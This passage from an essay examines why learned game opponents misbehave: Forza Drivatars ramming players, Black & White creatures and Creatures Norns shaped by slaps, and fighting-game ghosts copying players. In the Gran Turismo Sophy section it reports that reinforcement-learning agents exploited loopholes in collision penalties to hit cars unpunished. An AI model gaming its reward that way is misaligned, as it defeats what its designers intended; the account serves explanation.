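where a is the greatest sideways acceleration its tires can hold and r is the radius of its path. Suppose that a is 9.8 meters per second squared and that the fastest line has a radius of 100 meters. The car can then take the corner at about 31 meters per second, or 113 km/h. If a rival is alongside on the outside, the car may have to follow a tighter path with a radius of 70 meters, and its top speed falls to 94 km/h. A Drivatar that brakes where the ideal line tells it to will arrive 19 km/h too fast, slide outward and hit the rival. To avoid this it would have had to start braking about 15 meters earlier. The driver on the outside will feel that someone has deliberately pushed them off.

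Awkward merging could also explain reports of revenge. One player in the forum thread wrote that if you scraped a Drivatar's side, it would try to sideswipe you off the track. A car knocked off its line will steer back toward it, which looks like retaliation if the player is in the way. Turn 10 did not offer this explanation for the reports of revenge, but it relies only on the fault that the studio described.

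Turn 10's fix was a "multi-line" system, released with Update 20 in May 2025. The studio trained the opponents on several lines of traffic, so that a car forced off the best line can move smoothly to another. It also promised better race starts and collision avoidance. The studio published no collision counts from before and after the update, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The fix is consistent with the studio's explanation, and neither involves players' habits.

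Some of the ramming in the older games, which Turn 10 had blamed on players, probably had similar mechanical causes, because those cars also had to leave their few prepared lines to pass one another.

### Bowie Knife99

Forza Horizon 6, an open-world racing game developed by Playground Games, came out on 19 May 2026. Within a week, a Drivatar named Bowie Knife99 was notorious for ramming players, according to Windows Central's *WHY IS HE ALWAYS BULLYING ME*. One player lost a long scoring streak when it hit him. PC Gamer described clips of Drivatars, including Bowie Knife99, forcing players off the road, pushing them into trees and dropping out of the air onto their cars. Players filmed themselves taking revenge, and Microsoft's Xbox UK account wished everyone except Bowie Knife99 a happy bank holiday.

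According to GameStar's *Forza Horizon 6 hat einen eigenen Superschurken*, a player asked in an early Reddit post who Bowie Knife99 was, because the name kept leading his races. He had thought it was someone on his friends list until he saw it in strangers' videos too. The driver was therefore fast as well as rough, and appeared in many people's games.

Much of the press explained the behavior as one person's driving. ABP Live, citing Kotaku, wrote in *This Forza Horizon 6 AI Driver Has Already Crashed More Cars* (2026) that the game constantly records how people corner, drift, brake and treat other drivers, and that it had learned that this player enjoyed chaos. GAMES.GG told its readers they were racing "a statistical model of their worst impulses". ABP Live also repeated a popular theory that the player was an influencer who had received the game early. GameStar wondered whether the player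 was an aggressive beta tester but added that nobody could prove it.

These articles closely match how Microsoft used to describe Drivatars. *What's a Drivatar?*, by Manteomax on Forza's support site, quotes Microsoft's 2014 statement that Forza "learns from the driving behavior of actual players". But the page is about an older game, and Turn 10 had abandoned the method in the Motorsport series by 2026. An article that explains the 2026 game in the same terms may be repeating the old description.

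Insider Gaming's *Who is BowieKnife99?* instead said that many Drivatars copied real players but that this one seemed to be Playground's own creation, coded to fill empty places on the grid. It gave no source. GameStar and Xboxdynasty's *Forza Horizon 6* (2026) both found a private Xbox profile under the name, which suggests that an account exists. GameStar noted that the name lacks the icon that marks Playground's developers. According to a forum repost, SameTeem's *Forza Horizon 6 Has Its Own Boogeyman, and Players are Terrified* (2026), the games site IGN asked the account holder for comment and got no answer. Even if the account belongs to a real person, that explains only the name, since *Forza Motorsport* had already put real people's names on cars that did not drive like them.

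Bowie Knife99 could have become famous because of how the game fills races, even if its driving was not unusual. Insider Gaming says the game adds friends' Drivatars to a race first, then others. If it picked the others at random from more than six million players, hardly anyone would meet the same stranger twice. If it instead drew eleven opponents from a pool of 200 names, a player would have a 5.5% chance of meeting any given name in one race and a 94% chance of meeting it at least once in 50 races. Players would soon know the same drivers. Even if all 200 rammed equally often, one whose memorable name had already become a joke would collect the most clips, because players would film it and ignore the rest.

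### Does Forza Horizon 6 copy its players?

Playground Games does not seem to have said publicly whether the Drivatars in Forza Horizon 6 use player data. Game Industry Library says they do not, and describes them as independent agents that borrow only players' names and paintwork. It names no source, and its details, such as 19 racing lines per circuit, are those of *Forza Motorsport*. The claim is plausible, since Turn 10 also worked on Horizon 6 and had a newer system available. But Horizon races can run along streets and across open country, where a system built for closed circuits might not work.

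In an interview before the release, on the Official Xbox Podcast's *Forza Horizon 6 Devs*, design director Torben Ellert said the team had kept some computer-controlled cars off Tokyo's smaller roads so that nobody would meet a Drivatar in a truck coming the other way down an alley. The host then described a Drivatar, marked as belonging to a developer, that drove straight down the middle of the street and smashed everything in its path. He joked that someone at the studio had been interfering with the formula. Ellert replied that such chaos comes from players being together, and that no AI system could match the delight they bring. He did not say whether the car had learned its driving from the developer.

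The studio's patches are also evidence, because a developer who knows the cause of a fault will usually try to fix that cause. Three days after release, Playground Games acknowledged in *Thank You for Playing Forza Horizon 6!* (2026) that opponents were sometimes too fast, especially at higher difficulty levels, but it did not mention ramming. On 15 June, its *Forza Horizon 6 Series 2 Release Notes* (2026) announced better difficulty balancing. The full notes, which appear in Video Games Chronicle's *Forza Horizon 6 ‘Series 2’ update tweaks opponent behaviour*, also list a fix for an unspecified problem with how Drivatars start races. PC Gamer hoped the fix would stop them from hitting players side-on at the start line but expected little change in the rest of the race.

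The change most relevant to ramming came on 13 July, when Playground Games' *Forza Horizon 6 Italian Exotics Release Notes* (2026) put work to "reduce excessive AI collisions on corner entries" first in its list of improvements. In Turn 10's explanation the year before, cars braked at the wrong point for the path they were on, which one would expect to cause crashes at corner entries. The notes refer to AI drivers in general and do not mention a particular Drivatar or any change to recorded data. If one person's data had caused the collisions, the obvious remedy would have been to remove that person's Drivatar.

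That makes a general fault more likely than learning from one bad player, but does not prove it. Turn 10 had once placed limits on Drivatars that learned from players, and Playground could have done the same without mentioning it. Playground also had little reason to spoil a joke that was advertising the game for free. Windows Central's writer hoped the studio would leave Bowie Knife99 as it was.

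### Gran Turismo Sophy: learning not to ram

Gran Turismo Sophy shows much more clearly that a driver can learn to ram others without copying a driver who does. Sony AI trained it by reinforcement learning to race against people in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line!* (2022) describes an internal test just over a week before its first event against top players, in July 2021, in which the agents crashed into opponents to push them out of the way. Earlier agents, which lost reward for every collision whoever was at fault, had sometimes been too timid. With a very large penalty, one pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone. The researchers next tried to penalize only collisions that the agent had caused, but every version had loopholes that let it hit cars without penalty. They finally combined a small penalty for any contact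 with larger ones for worse offenses. The penalty for running into the back of a car grew with the square of the difference in speed, so it was four times as large at 20 km/h as at 10. On one track they added a further penalty for contact that was probably the agent's fault, such as sideswiping someone on a straight. At the event the agents committed two collision offenses and received a warning, while the human drivers committed one offense.

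The researchers also found that the choice of training opponents affected how agents drove. They trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups of opponents, none of them human, and then raced them against a later version of Sophy. Agents that had trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions because they had not learned to deal with other driving styles. Agents that had trained against accident-prone opponents learned that being close to another car tended to end in a crash, so they kept away from other cars and were not very competitive. An imitation learner given recordings of those opponents would have copied their accidents instead. Agents trained against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents were the fastest and cleanest.

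Ramming on its own is therefore weak evidence that an agent learned from players. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Forza Horizon 6 copies its players, and that a notorious rammer would emerge in 90% of games with copied drivers and 60% of games without them. Hearing about Bowie Knife99 should then raise your estimate that the game copies players to 60%, because 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. More clips of the same car would add very little. The evidence would be much stronger if the account's owner drove gently for a month and Bowie Knife99 then calmed down while other Drivatars at the same difficulty kept ramming.

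## Pets trained by reward and punishment: Black & White and Creatures

Players can more easily check whether a virtual pet behaves as it was taught, because most of its lessons come from one player, who remembers giving them. Players of Forza Horizon 6 could not check whether Bowie Knife99 drove like the person it was named after, because they did not know that person. In Black & White, which Lionhead released in 2001, each player raises a giant animal that learns from strokes, slaps and example, and some of these animals learned to eat villagers. In Creatures (1996), players look after small furry animals called Norns, which learn from tickles and slaps. Some players mistreated their Norns on purpose and published them, which angered other players.

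### How the creature chose what to do

In Black & White, the player is a god who needs villagers' worship to perform miracles, and villagers will worship out of love or fear. *Morality Play* (Robertson, 2001) describes an early task in which villagers ask the god to help a woman find her sick brother. The player can help her, ignore her, or kill the brother and bring her the body. The game grades such choices on a scale from good to evil, so its designers had planned for cruelty as a way to play.

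Each player also picks an animal called the creature, such as a cow, an ape or a turtle. It acts on its own, and the player can train it to perform miracles and fight other gods' creatures. Richard Evans designed the AI. According to Wexler, who drew on Evans's design notes, the developers wanted the creature to be "plausible, malleable, and lovable" and useful to its master.

Evans used different techniques for different purposes. Stored numbers describe individual objects, for example by how much they obstruct walking (1.0 for a fence, 0.5 for a shallow river and 0.1 for a rock). Decision trees, which sort things through a series of questions, represent what the creature has learned about kinds of objects, such as what is good to eat. Perceptrons, the simplest sort of neural network, compute its desires by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results.

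The creature acts on a desire by looking it up in a table. If it is hungry, the matching action is to find something to eat, and the creature uses what it has learned about food to decide what to look for. The game then finds the nearest source, and a separate program written by Scawen Roberts works out a route around the obstacles and moves the body. The creature does not plan a series of actions toward a goal, which Wexler considered a drastic omission.

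A simplified example with invented numbers shows how one desire can win over another. The strength of a desire is

D = Σₖ wₖ xₖ

where each xₖ measures one reason for having the desire, and the weight wₖ sets how much that reason counts. Suppose that the creature's lack of energy is 0.6, that the sight of food counts as 0.9, and that both weights are 0.5. Its hunger is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. If its anger stands at 0.4, it will eat.

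### What a slap changes

After the creature does something, the player can zoom in and use the mouse to stroke or slap it. Wexler writes that this changes how good an idea the action seems to the creature, and that creatures also learn how sensitive to be to each of their desires.

Suppose a slap in this example lowers each weight by 0.2 times its input. After one slap, the weights are 0.38 and 0.32, and hunger in the same situation falls to about 0.52, so the creature still eats. After a second slap, the weights are 0.26 and 0.14, and hunger is about 0.28. That is below its anger of 0.4, so the creature leaves the food alone and looks for something to attack. A player who slapped it twice for eating a villager, hoping for a gentler animal, may have made things worse.

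The player in this example objected to what the creature ate, but the slaps reduced its appetite for everything. A slap does not show whether the player objected to the eating or to the particular food. Wexler does not explain how the game divided a slap's effect between the desire and the object, which would affect how easily players could teach the lesson they intended.

### Learning which towns to attack

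A creature stores what it learns about objects in decision trees. Wexler reproduces an example from Evans's notes in which a creature attacks nine towns and the player responds to each attack. The feedback ranges from −1.0 for severe punishment to positive values for approval.

| Town attacked | Defense | Tribe | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Weak | Celtic | −1.0 |
| Enemy | Weak | Celtic | +0.4 |
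| Friendly | Strong | Norse | −1.0 |
| Enemy | Strong | Norse | −0.2 |
| Friendly | Medium | Greek | −1.0 |
| Enemy | Medium | Greek | +0.2 |
| Enemy | Strong | Greek | −0.4 |
| Enemy | Medium | Aztec | 0.0 |
| Friendly | Weak | Aztec | −1.0 |

The game uses these nine attacks to build a decision tree that tells the creature which towns to attack when it is angry. Evans wrote that the program looks for the attributes that best divide the attacks into "groups with similar feedback values". He based it on Ross Quinlan's ID3 algorithm, which chooses each question to minimize the disorder, or entropy, of the resulting groups. According to *Postcard from GDC 2005* (Sánchez-Crespo Dalmau, 2005), the creature used ID3 to predict the player's reaction, so a "yes" in the tree means that the player will probably approve.

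The tree's starting point depends on how alike the feedback is within each group. The sum of the squared differences between each member's feedback and its group's average measures this, with a smaller total meaning more similar feedback.

| First question | Spread left in the groups |
|---|---|
| None (all nine towns together) | 2.62 |
| Is the town friendly or an enemy? | 0.40 |
| How strong is its defense? | 2.48 |
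| Which tribe lives there? | 2.52 |

Splitting the towns into friends and enemies is by far the best first step. All four friendly towns earned −1.0, so the answer for them is "no". The five enemy towns still range from −0.4 to +0.4. Splitting them by defense cuts the remaining spread from 0.40 to 0.04, while splitting them by tribe cuts it only to 0.18, so defense comes next. The weakly defended enemy town earned approval and the two strongly defended ones earned punishment. Of the two with medium defense, the Greek town earned +0.2 and the Aztec town 0.0, so the program also has to check the tribe.

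The resulting rule is to attack an enemy town if its defense is weak, or if its defense is medium and its people are Greek, and to leave all other towns alone.

How hard the player slaps also matters. Suppose that the program sorted the feedback only into approval and everything else. If a share p of a group earned approval, its entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Dividing the towns by friend or enemy leaves an average entropy of 0.539 per town, and dividing them by tribe leaves 0.528, so by this measure the tree would have started with tribe. Evans's tree instead starts with friend or enemy, which makes sense if the program counted −1.0 as much worse than −0.2. A player who always slapped with the same force would have given the program less information.

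Parts of the rule rest on very little evidence. The creature attacked only one weakly defended enemy town, which was Celtic, but the rule now covers weakly defended enemy towns of every tribe. If the player had approved of that attack out of a dislike of Celts, the creature would have learned the wrong reason. The rule spares Aztec towns with medium defenses because of a single feedback score of 0.0, which might only mean that the player was looking elsewhere at the time.

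### Learning from orders and by watching

A player could also teach the creature without touching it. Wexler reports that a creature takes an order as a sign that the action is good. If the player repeatedly orders it to attack a certain kind of villager, it may begin to attack those villagers unprompted. A player who uses the creature to fight a war is therefore training it, whether or not they intend to.

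The creature also watches villagers, other creatures and the player, and may imitate any of them. It records what the player is like and uses this to work out which actions would please the player most. *Mind Games* (Cass, 2002) calls this "empathic learning". For example, if the player throws fireballs at another tribe's village, the creature guesses that the player dislikes foreign tribes and starts trampling foreigners. The player can later teach it to trample only hostile ones.

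Behavioral cloning predicts the recorded action, whereas the creature copied its guess at the player's purpose, so it could do cruel things that no player had shown it. The player in Cass's example threw fireballs but never trampled anybody. Such a guess can easily be too broad, because the same fireball could come from a dislike of all foreigners, of this one tribe, or of enemies in general. Evans's example of nine attacks shows how a player could correct it. Four severe punishments for attacking friendly towns were enough to make the creature's decision tree check first whether a town was friend or enemy.

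### How a creature came to eat villagers

A creature in Black & White can eat its first villager without any prompting from a cruel player. According to Wexler, it knows from the start that eating satisfies hunger, but not which things are good to eat. It may bite a fence, find that it tastes horrible and does little for its hunger, and change its decision tree for food accordingly. A hungry creature that tries a villager is experimenting in the same way. If the villager is filling, the experience will encourage the creature to eat another unless the player steps in. Any cruelty comes from the player, who can punish the meal, ignore it or reward it.

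Some players wanted a creature that ate people. Robertson describes how a player can feed the creature villagers instead of grass and stroke it after each such meal. The creature also imitates its master, so it could have learned to throw villagers by watching the player. The player can pick villagers up, and Lionhead's interface used the speed of the mouse to distinguish a gentle toss from a violent throw. A player who flung villagers across the island for fun was showing the creature how to do it, and a player who only meant to put a villager down but moved the mouse too fast may have done the same by accident.

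Other players tried to stop their creatures from eating people and failed. In PC Gamer's *Reinstall*, a writer returning to the game slapped his ape for eating a person and patted it for eating a pig, but it then ate a villager. The pat may have increased its general appetite, or it may have been so hungry that one slap made no difference. Two meals may also have been too few for it to tell what the writer objected to. If it had eaten the person near a temple and the pig in a field, for example, the slap and the pat could equally have taught it to eat in fields, and it would then eat the next villager it met in one.

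A badly timed slap could also teach the creature the wrong lesson. The creature has to work out which earlier action a punishment was for, which is called the credit assignment problem, and a player who has to zoom in before slapping will often be late. Suppose the creature in Evans's example attacks the friendly Greek town, then goes straight on to attack the weakly defended enemy town of the Celts, and the player's slap for the first attack arrives after the second. The Greek attack then gets a feedback of 0.0 instead of −1.0, and the Celtic attack gets −1.0 instead of +0.4.

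That single late slap, given for attacking a friend, changes the whole tree. Splitting the towns by friend or enemy now leaves a spread of 1.60, while splitting them by defense leaves 0.37, so the program splits by defense first. All three weakly defended towns have earned −1.0, and the creature will no longer attack any of them, whether friend or enemy, even though its master wanted it to attack the enemies. The towns of medium defense have an average feedback of +0.07, so a program that stopped splitting there would attack them all, including the friendly ones.

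The player would probably not guess the cause. The creature seems spiteful or stupid, and the obvious response is to slap it again. If that slap is also late, it gives the creature another wrong example to learn from.

### Making the lessons visible

Lionhead showed players what they had taught mainly through the creature's body. Every creature starts out neutral, and its shape, skin and movements change as it becomes good or evil, fat or thin, and strong or weak. Robertson reports that a creature trained to eat villagers begins to look demonic, and that evil creatures walk bent over. Paul McLaughlin, the art director, counted about thirty obvious differences. The landscape changes too, and an evil god's land has brown grass, dark skies and bats. A player who notices these signs can reward the creature for eating grass, or make it even nastier by feeding it more villagers.

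These signs are too vague to help correct a particular mistake, because the player cannot tell which meal or attack led to a creature's horns. The player's own choices also count toward good and evil, so a creature's looks are poor evidence of what it has learned. For example, a player who kills villagers may well have a demonic-looking cow that prefers to eat grass.

The creature's eyes are more useful. According to Tale of Tales' *Black & White*, it regularly looks toward whatever it is walking to, shows interest in a thing before going over to examine it, and turns to the player for advice when it doesn't know what to do. A player who watches its eyes may see that it has targeted a villager in time to act. This does not solve the problem of the late slap, but the player can more easily tell what the creature was about to do.

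Evans's choice of techniques helped the studio in a similar way, because a programmer can read a decision tree and find the question that sent the creature to the wrong town. Steve Rabin, who edits a series of books on game AI, told Cass that when a neural network misbehaves, you can't remove the broken part without destroying the good parts around it. Lionhead used networks only for the creature's desires, wrote the creature's basic knowledge by hand, and did not let the villagers learn. The villagers follow tables, and if the player sets one down next to a tree, he will chop wood until he dies unless someone interrupts him.

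The studio also changed how creatures learned as they aged. In GameSpot's *Black & White Updated Q&A*, project lead Peter Molyneux said that Lionhead had studied psychology texts on child development but moved away from them because they did not work in the game. He said creatures learned best between the ages of three and eight, with one creature year equal to about an hour of play. About a thousand people had tested the game by the time of the interview, the youngest five years old.

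With a peak like this, a mistake in the third hour probably counts for more than the same mistake in the twentieth. Molyneux said there was no limit to what a creature could learn, but also that it could become set in its ways. McLaughlin told Robertson that it "can take a lot to pull a creature back from an extreme". This makes a creature seem more like a real animal, but it is hard on players who taught theirs badly before they understood how teaching worked.

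### The hot rock

Molyneux told GameSpot a story that suggests a far more cunning animal. His creature, a wolf, had been playing catch with the creature of Andy Robson, Lionhead's head of testing. Robson's creature got fed up and, while the wolf was not looking, heated a rock in a fire and pushed it with its feet into the wolf's pile. The wolf picked up the rock and burned its hands.

Wexler's account rules out a deliberate trick by Robson's creature, because creatures looked up one action for each desire and could not plan a sequence. To trick the wolf on purpose, the creature would have had to know that fire heats rocks, that hot rocks hurt, that the wolf would pick this one up, and that the wolf must not see it being heated. It would also have had to carry out several actions in order before getting any result.

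The events themselves may well have happened. A creature that plays with rocks near a fire will sometimes drop one in it, and a creature that kicks rocks around will sometimes kick one into a pile. Lionhead's staff would have remembered the time both happened together. Or a programmer may have written the trick by hand. Molyneux told the story days before the game was finished, when he had every reason to promote it, and the story is cruel because of the intention he read into the creature's actions. The fireball story is easier to believe because it involves only one guess and one action.

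Players could have tested simpler claims themselves. Two creatures of the same species start out the same, so a player could stroke one for eating villagers, slap the other for doing the same, and compare what they eat a few hours later. The test would need several pairs, because one pair might differ by chance. Forza players could not run such a test, because they could not retrain a Drivatar from nothing and watch every lesson it received.

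### How slaps taught a Norn

Creatures came out five years before Black & White and required more of the player at first. According to Times Higher Education's *Nine hours to live in Eden*, the player hatches Norns from eggs and must offer them food to keep them alive for more than a few minutes. The mouse pointer appears as a hand, and the player teaches a Norn right from wrong by clicking its nose to tickle it or its rear to slap it.

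In *Black & White*, a slap becomes a number next to an action in a list of examples. The Norns, the pets in *Creatures*, have no such list. Zucconi (2020) explains in *The AI of Creatures* that a neural network controls what a Norn does, and that rewards and punishments rewire this network with the help of a simulated biochemistry. The makers of *Creatures* told *Game Developer* that their approach was "a way of thinking rather than a bolt-on black box".

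Broadly, a network chooses an action through connections from what the animal senses to what it can do. A slap releases a chemical that weakens the connections the animal has just used, and a tickle releases one that strengthens them. For this to work, the network must keep a fading trace of which connections were recently active.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trace halves every second. A Norn does something wrong and walks over to the player's hand, and the player slaps it three seconds after the offense and half a second after it arrives. The trace for the offense has faded to 0.5³ = 0.125, while the trace for walking to the hand is still about 0.71. The Norn therefore gets more than five times as much punishment for coming to the player as for misbehaving. It will become shy of the hand and go on misbehaving. Dog owners make the same mistake when they call their dog over to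 scold it.

It is also harder to see what a Norn has learned. Evans's tree contains the question "friendly or enemy?", which a person can point to. What a Norn learns is stored in the strengths of many connections, and the player can only watch how it behaves.

### What a tortured Norn learned

The players who published mistreated Norns had been cruel to them, but that does not mean the Norns became cruel. Slaps teach a Norn what to avoid, so a player who slaps it for everything gives it a reason to avoid everything.

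Suppose a Norn has four habits: coming to the hand, playing with a toy, hitting another Norn, and sitting still. Each starts with a strength of 1.0, and the Norn chooses among them in proportion to their strength. Each slap lowers the strength of the habit it follows by 0.1. The player slaps the Norn eight times for each of the three active habits but only once for sitting still, because a motionless Norn attracts less attention. The first column shows the results. The second column shows the results when the player never slaps the Norn for hitting others.

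| Habit | At the start | Slapped for all activity | Slapped for all activity except hitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coming to the hand | 25% | 13% | 9% |
| Playing with a toy | 25% | 13% | 9% |
| Hitting another Norn | 25% | 13% | 43% |
| Sitting still | 25% | 60% | 39% |

A Norn that is slapped for all activity mostly sits still, and it hits other Norns about half as often as before. This suggests that indiscriminate torture teaches a Norn to be inactive. To make a Norn violent, a player must either tickle it for hitting or slap it for every activity except hitting. In the last column, the Norn becomes violent without any reward because hitting is the only activity the player doesn't punish.

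The model leaves out hunger, illness and injury, all of which could make an animal look traumatized. A neglected Norn may sit still because it is starving, even if its network has not changed. To tell this apart from learning, someone would have to feed the Norn, let it recover and see whether it still flinched from the hand. Improvement with food alone would mean the cause was physical, while improvement only after many tickles would mean the Norn had learned to be afraid.

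Players mostly argued about whether people should treat Norns like this at all. The answer depends on whether a Norn can suffer. Zucconi, who discovered the game at the age of eleven, writes that Norns were alive, or as close to it as a home computer of 1996 could manage. Having a simulated body with chemicals and a brain makes them seem more alive. But the chemical released by a slap makes an action less likely, just as the −1.0 in Evans's table does, and hardly anyone would say that a table entry is in pain. Anyone who thinks that a Norn can suffer needs to explain what the simulated chemistry adds. Even if Norns can't suffer, people could still dislike a hobby that consists of making something behave as if it were suffering.

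Molyneux told GameSpot that the creatures in Black & White had at first been a man and a woman, and that Lionhead replaced them with animals because it seemed "a bit strange to hit or stroke humans". The program could have learned from slaps in the same way with human characters.

### When the player wants a cruel pet

If a player sets out to raise a monster and gets one, the learning has worked. In Black & White, villagers can worship out of fear and the creature's body can grow demonic, so the designers prepared for players to raise evil creatures. Robertson quotes McLaughlin on the pleasure of showing other people a nasty, overweight cow with a tattoo and sunglasses. That cow eats villagers in the player's own game, whereas Forza's rammers were a problem because strangers had to race against them.

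The same behavior is a failure if the player was trying to prevent it. The PC Gamer writer's ape and the creature whose behavior was shaped by a late slap did what their training had taught them, but not what their players meant to teach. A studio that looked only at a creature's behavior could not tell these cases from ones where the player taught cruelty on purpose. It would also need to know what the player wanted, and strokes and slaps are a noisy record of that. Players also change their minds. Someone who enjoyed a man-eater for an evening may want a gentle animal the next day, and the more slowly the creature unlearns, the longer the player has to live with the earlier joke.

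One player's training could also affect other players' pets. Lionhead let players take their creatures online, where the animals could cooperate, compete and change, and Molyneux said that they would bring what they had learned back into the single-player game. Since creatures imitate each other, a vicious one could teach its habits to a pet whose owner had never encouraged them. That owner would have the same complaint as a Forza player pushed off the road by a stranger's Drivatar.

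## Fighting games: opponents that copy one player's tactics

Several fighting games let players train a ghost, a computer-controlled fighter that copies their tactics, and then spar with it or send it out to fight other people. A creature in Black & White could turn out quite unlike its player, but developers want a ghost to fight like its player, faults included. The person who trained it knows those faults and can look for them. Players and reviewers have reported ghosts that repeat one move, fail at the same combos and, in one clip, taunt. A ghost can also go wrong less obviously, by learning from fights against the wrong kind of opponent.

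### How Killer Instinct builds a Shadow

In Killer Instinct, a fighting game for Microsoft's Xbox One, ghosts are called Shadows. The studio Iron Galaxy announced them in 2015. Its creative director, Kraig Kujawa, said players often could not find an opponent at their own level, GamesRadar+ reported. A Shadow would let people fight a copy of a friend or a stranger at any time. According to Xbox Wire's *Fear Your Shadow in Killer Instinct*, the copy would use its owner's combos and tactics and make the same mistakes.

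To build a ghost, the game records each match as a series of situations, each paired with what the player did. A situation might include the distance between the fighters, whether one of them is in the air or in a corner, how full their meters are (gauges that fill during a fight and allow stronger moves), and the last few moves. In a new fight, the program looks for recorded situations that resemble the current one and has the ghost do what the player did then.

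Neal's *Shadow Training Manual, V1.0*, a guide by one of Iron Galaxy's designers, explains that a Shadow's memory consists of the matches its owner has chosen to save. Suppose the owner often uses an overhead, an attack that opponents must block standing up, and the opponent blocked it in every saved match. The Shadow will have a follow-up for a blocked overhead but no combo for one that hits, because the saved matches must include an outcome before the Shadow can copy what the owner does next.

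Killer Instinct also sorts the data by opposing character, so that a Shadow can fight the slow Chief Thunder differently from the nimble Riptor. If a Shadow has fewer than three recorded matches against a character, it uses data from matches against another one, which the developers call a "Brain Transplant". In a game with twenty characters, a player would need at least 60 matches to avoid this for each fighter they wanted to copy. Neal adds that complicated fighters need more matches. For example, Maya's Shadow has to learn what its owner does with different numbers and types of daggers.

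Data borrowed from other matchups can make a Shadow play badly in a way its owner never does. A slow, patient approach that works against Thunder may be hopeless against Riptor, and someone who fights the Shadow as Riptor will see it use tactics that the owner uses only against Thunder.

Hand-written rules fill other gaps. Players can interrupt an opponent's combo with a "combo breaker" if they respond to the attack correctly. When a new Shadow meets an attack it has never seen, it occasionally guesses, and its guesses succeed 33% of the time regardless of its owner's skill. Shadows also have human reaction times. Bruce Hayles, an engineer at Iron Galaxy, said in GamesRadar+'s *Thought Shao Kahn was tough?* that everything a Shadow does is something its owner has done before, and that a player who never blocks will get a Shadow that never blocks. Neal's manual shows that this was not quite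 true, at least for Shadows with little data.

Another rule makes Shadows avoid choosing the same action over and over, but it does little to prevent spamming, the habit of repeating one strong move. Neal notes that every recording counts as a separate action. Suppose there are ten recordings of a situation, eight of a sweep and two of a block, and the program rules out only the recording it has just used. After a sweep, the chance of another sweep the next time the situation comes up is 7 in 9, or 78%, instead of 80%. The rule does stop a move the player recorded only once from taking over.

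### Habits that players recognized

The clearest reports of inherited habits come from Tekken 8, which Bandai Namco released in January 2024. Its ghosts learn while the player is fighting them. The director, Kohei Ikeda, says in Ellison's *the minds behind Tekken 8 reveal how they made a masterpiece* that earlier ghosts did not move as the team had imagined even after several hundred games, but the new one reproduces a player's style immediately. Michael Murray, the series' producer, told Geek Culture that the older ghosts remembered certain combos, while the new ones learn how a person dashes, attacks and dodges.

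Reviewers quickly saw their own weaknesses in their ghosts. Gamer Matters' *Killer Instinct's Coolest Feature Lives On In Tekken 8* reports that the ghost was easy to beat in the first few fights, then began to make the reviewer's own blunders. Once, it stepped back and tried to counter a throw at the same moment as the reviewer. At a preview event run by the publisher, Dot Esports found that within minutes a ghost was missing with heavy opening attacks and failing to finish combos, just as its trainer did. These two faults are weak evidence on their own that the ghost had learned from its trainer, because a poor copy would also miss attacks and fail to finish combos.

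The best report of spamming comes from a Sony writer on PlayStation Blog. The more the writer used one special move in *Tekken 8*, the more the ghost that copied their play used it too. An opponent with hand-written rules may also repeat special moves, but the writer would not expect it to repeat them more as the player did. This is one person's impression on a promotional blog, but a ghost that annoys players by repeating one move would be an odd thing to invent for an advertisement.

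In one report, a ghost also learned to taunt. According to Buzzaria's *Tekken 8 players are already training AI characters to teabag*, a player called Fergus_TK trained his ghost to crouch repeatedly, an insult known as teabagging, whenever it failed to finish a combo. The article is an anonymous repost and deserves little weight, but the mechanism is plausible because the insult consists of ordinary commands, which the recording contains.

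Samurai Shodown, which the Japanese company SNK released in 2019, shows how easily players can recognize themselves in a poor copy. In Wong's *Samurai Shodown's Dojo Mode Is Pretty Useless*, the ghost that copied the reviewer opened matches as he did, but then frantically grabbed, dodged and made light slashes, although he preferred medium and heavy ones. Other players' ghosts floundered in the same way, regardless of their scores. The reviewer for The Next Web's *Samurai Shodown will kick your ass, then encourage you to improve* (2019) found the copy more convincing, recognizing their own needless blocking from across the screen and accidental habit of spamming a light attack.

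Both ghosts overused light attacks, but only one of the two reviewers admitted to the habit. The overuse may therefore have been a fault in the system that happened to match that reviewer's play. Nobuyuki Kuroki, who directed the game at SNK, told Unreal Engine (2019) that the feature used deep learning (training a neural network with many layers), and that after weeks of testing the team was unsure how to improve it.

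Nintendo's approach gives the player less influence. Players scan toy figures called amiibo into a Super Smash Bros. game to summon fighters they can train. Wong, who preferred them to SNK's ghosts, says the amiibo fighters in Super Smash Bros. Ultimate generally play well, following a basic built-in AI and favoring the moves their owner taught them. GamesRadar+ was less impressed by the earlier Wii U version and complained that such systems used only some of a player's tactics some of the time. If the built-in program does most of the fighting, a player's bad habits can harm the fighter's play less, but the fighter also resembles the player less.

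### Training against the wrong opponents

Hayles told GamesRadar+ that fighting an ordinary computer opponent is in many ways "a different game" from fighting a person. Such an opponent follows hand-written rules, and the student paper *Player Imitation* says that players beat it largely by exploiting its fixed patterns. Even KenBot, a Street Fighter IV program with inhuman reflexes that its maker sent online in 2014, lost to the few people who recognized its patterns.

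A player who trains a ghost against computer opponents therefore teaches it how to beat computer opponents. Suppose the computer is bad at stopping jumping attacks. A jump-in deals 20 points of damage if it lands, and the attacker takes 30 if the opponent stops it. It lands 90% of the time against the computer and 30% of the time against people. On average, the attacker gains 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30 = 15 points per jump against the computer and loses 15 against people, so a sensible player will jump often against the computer and rarely against people. Suppose this player has had 400 chances to jump in against the computer and 100 against people.

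| Opponent in the recordings | Chances to jump in | Jump-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| People | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Both together | 500 | 250 (50%) |

A ghost that samples from all the recordings, regardless of the opponent, will jump in half the time. Against people, that is five times as often as its owner would, and the ghost will lose health on average each time. Anyone watching would think the owner is reckless, although the owner plays carefully against people.

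All three games that build ghosts from individual players' recordings are open to this problem. Killer Instinct accepts data from fights against the computer, other Shadows or people. In Tekken 8, the ghost learns from both online matches and Arcade Quest, a mode against computer opponents, according to Siliconera. Samurai Shodown is the most exposed, because SNK announced that its ghosts would learn from the offline battle modes, as DSOGaming reported. That could help explain why even high-scoring players had hopeless ghosts, but a badly trained network would also play badly. None of the studios seems to have compared ghosts trained on fights against the computer with ghosts trained on fights against people, so the size of the effect is unknown.

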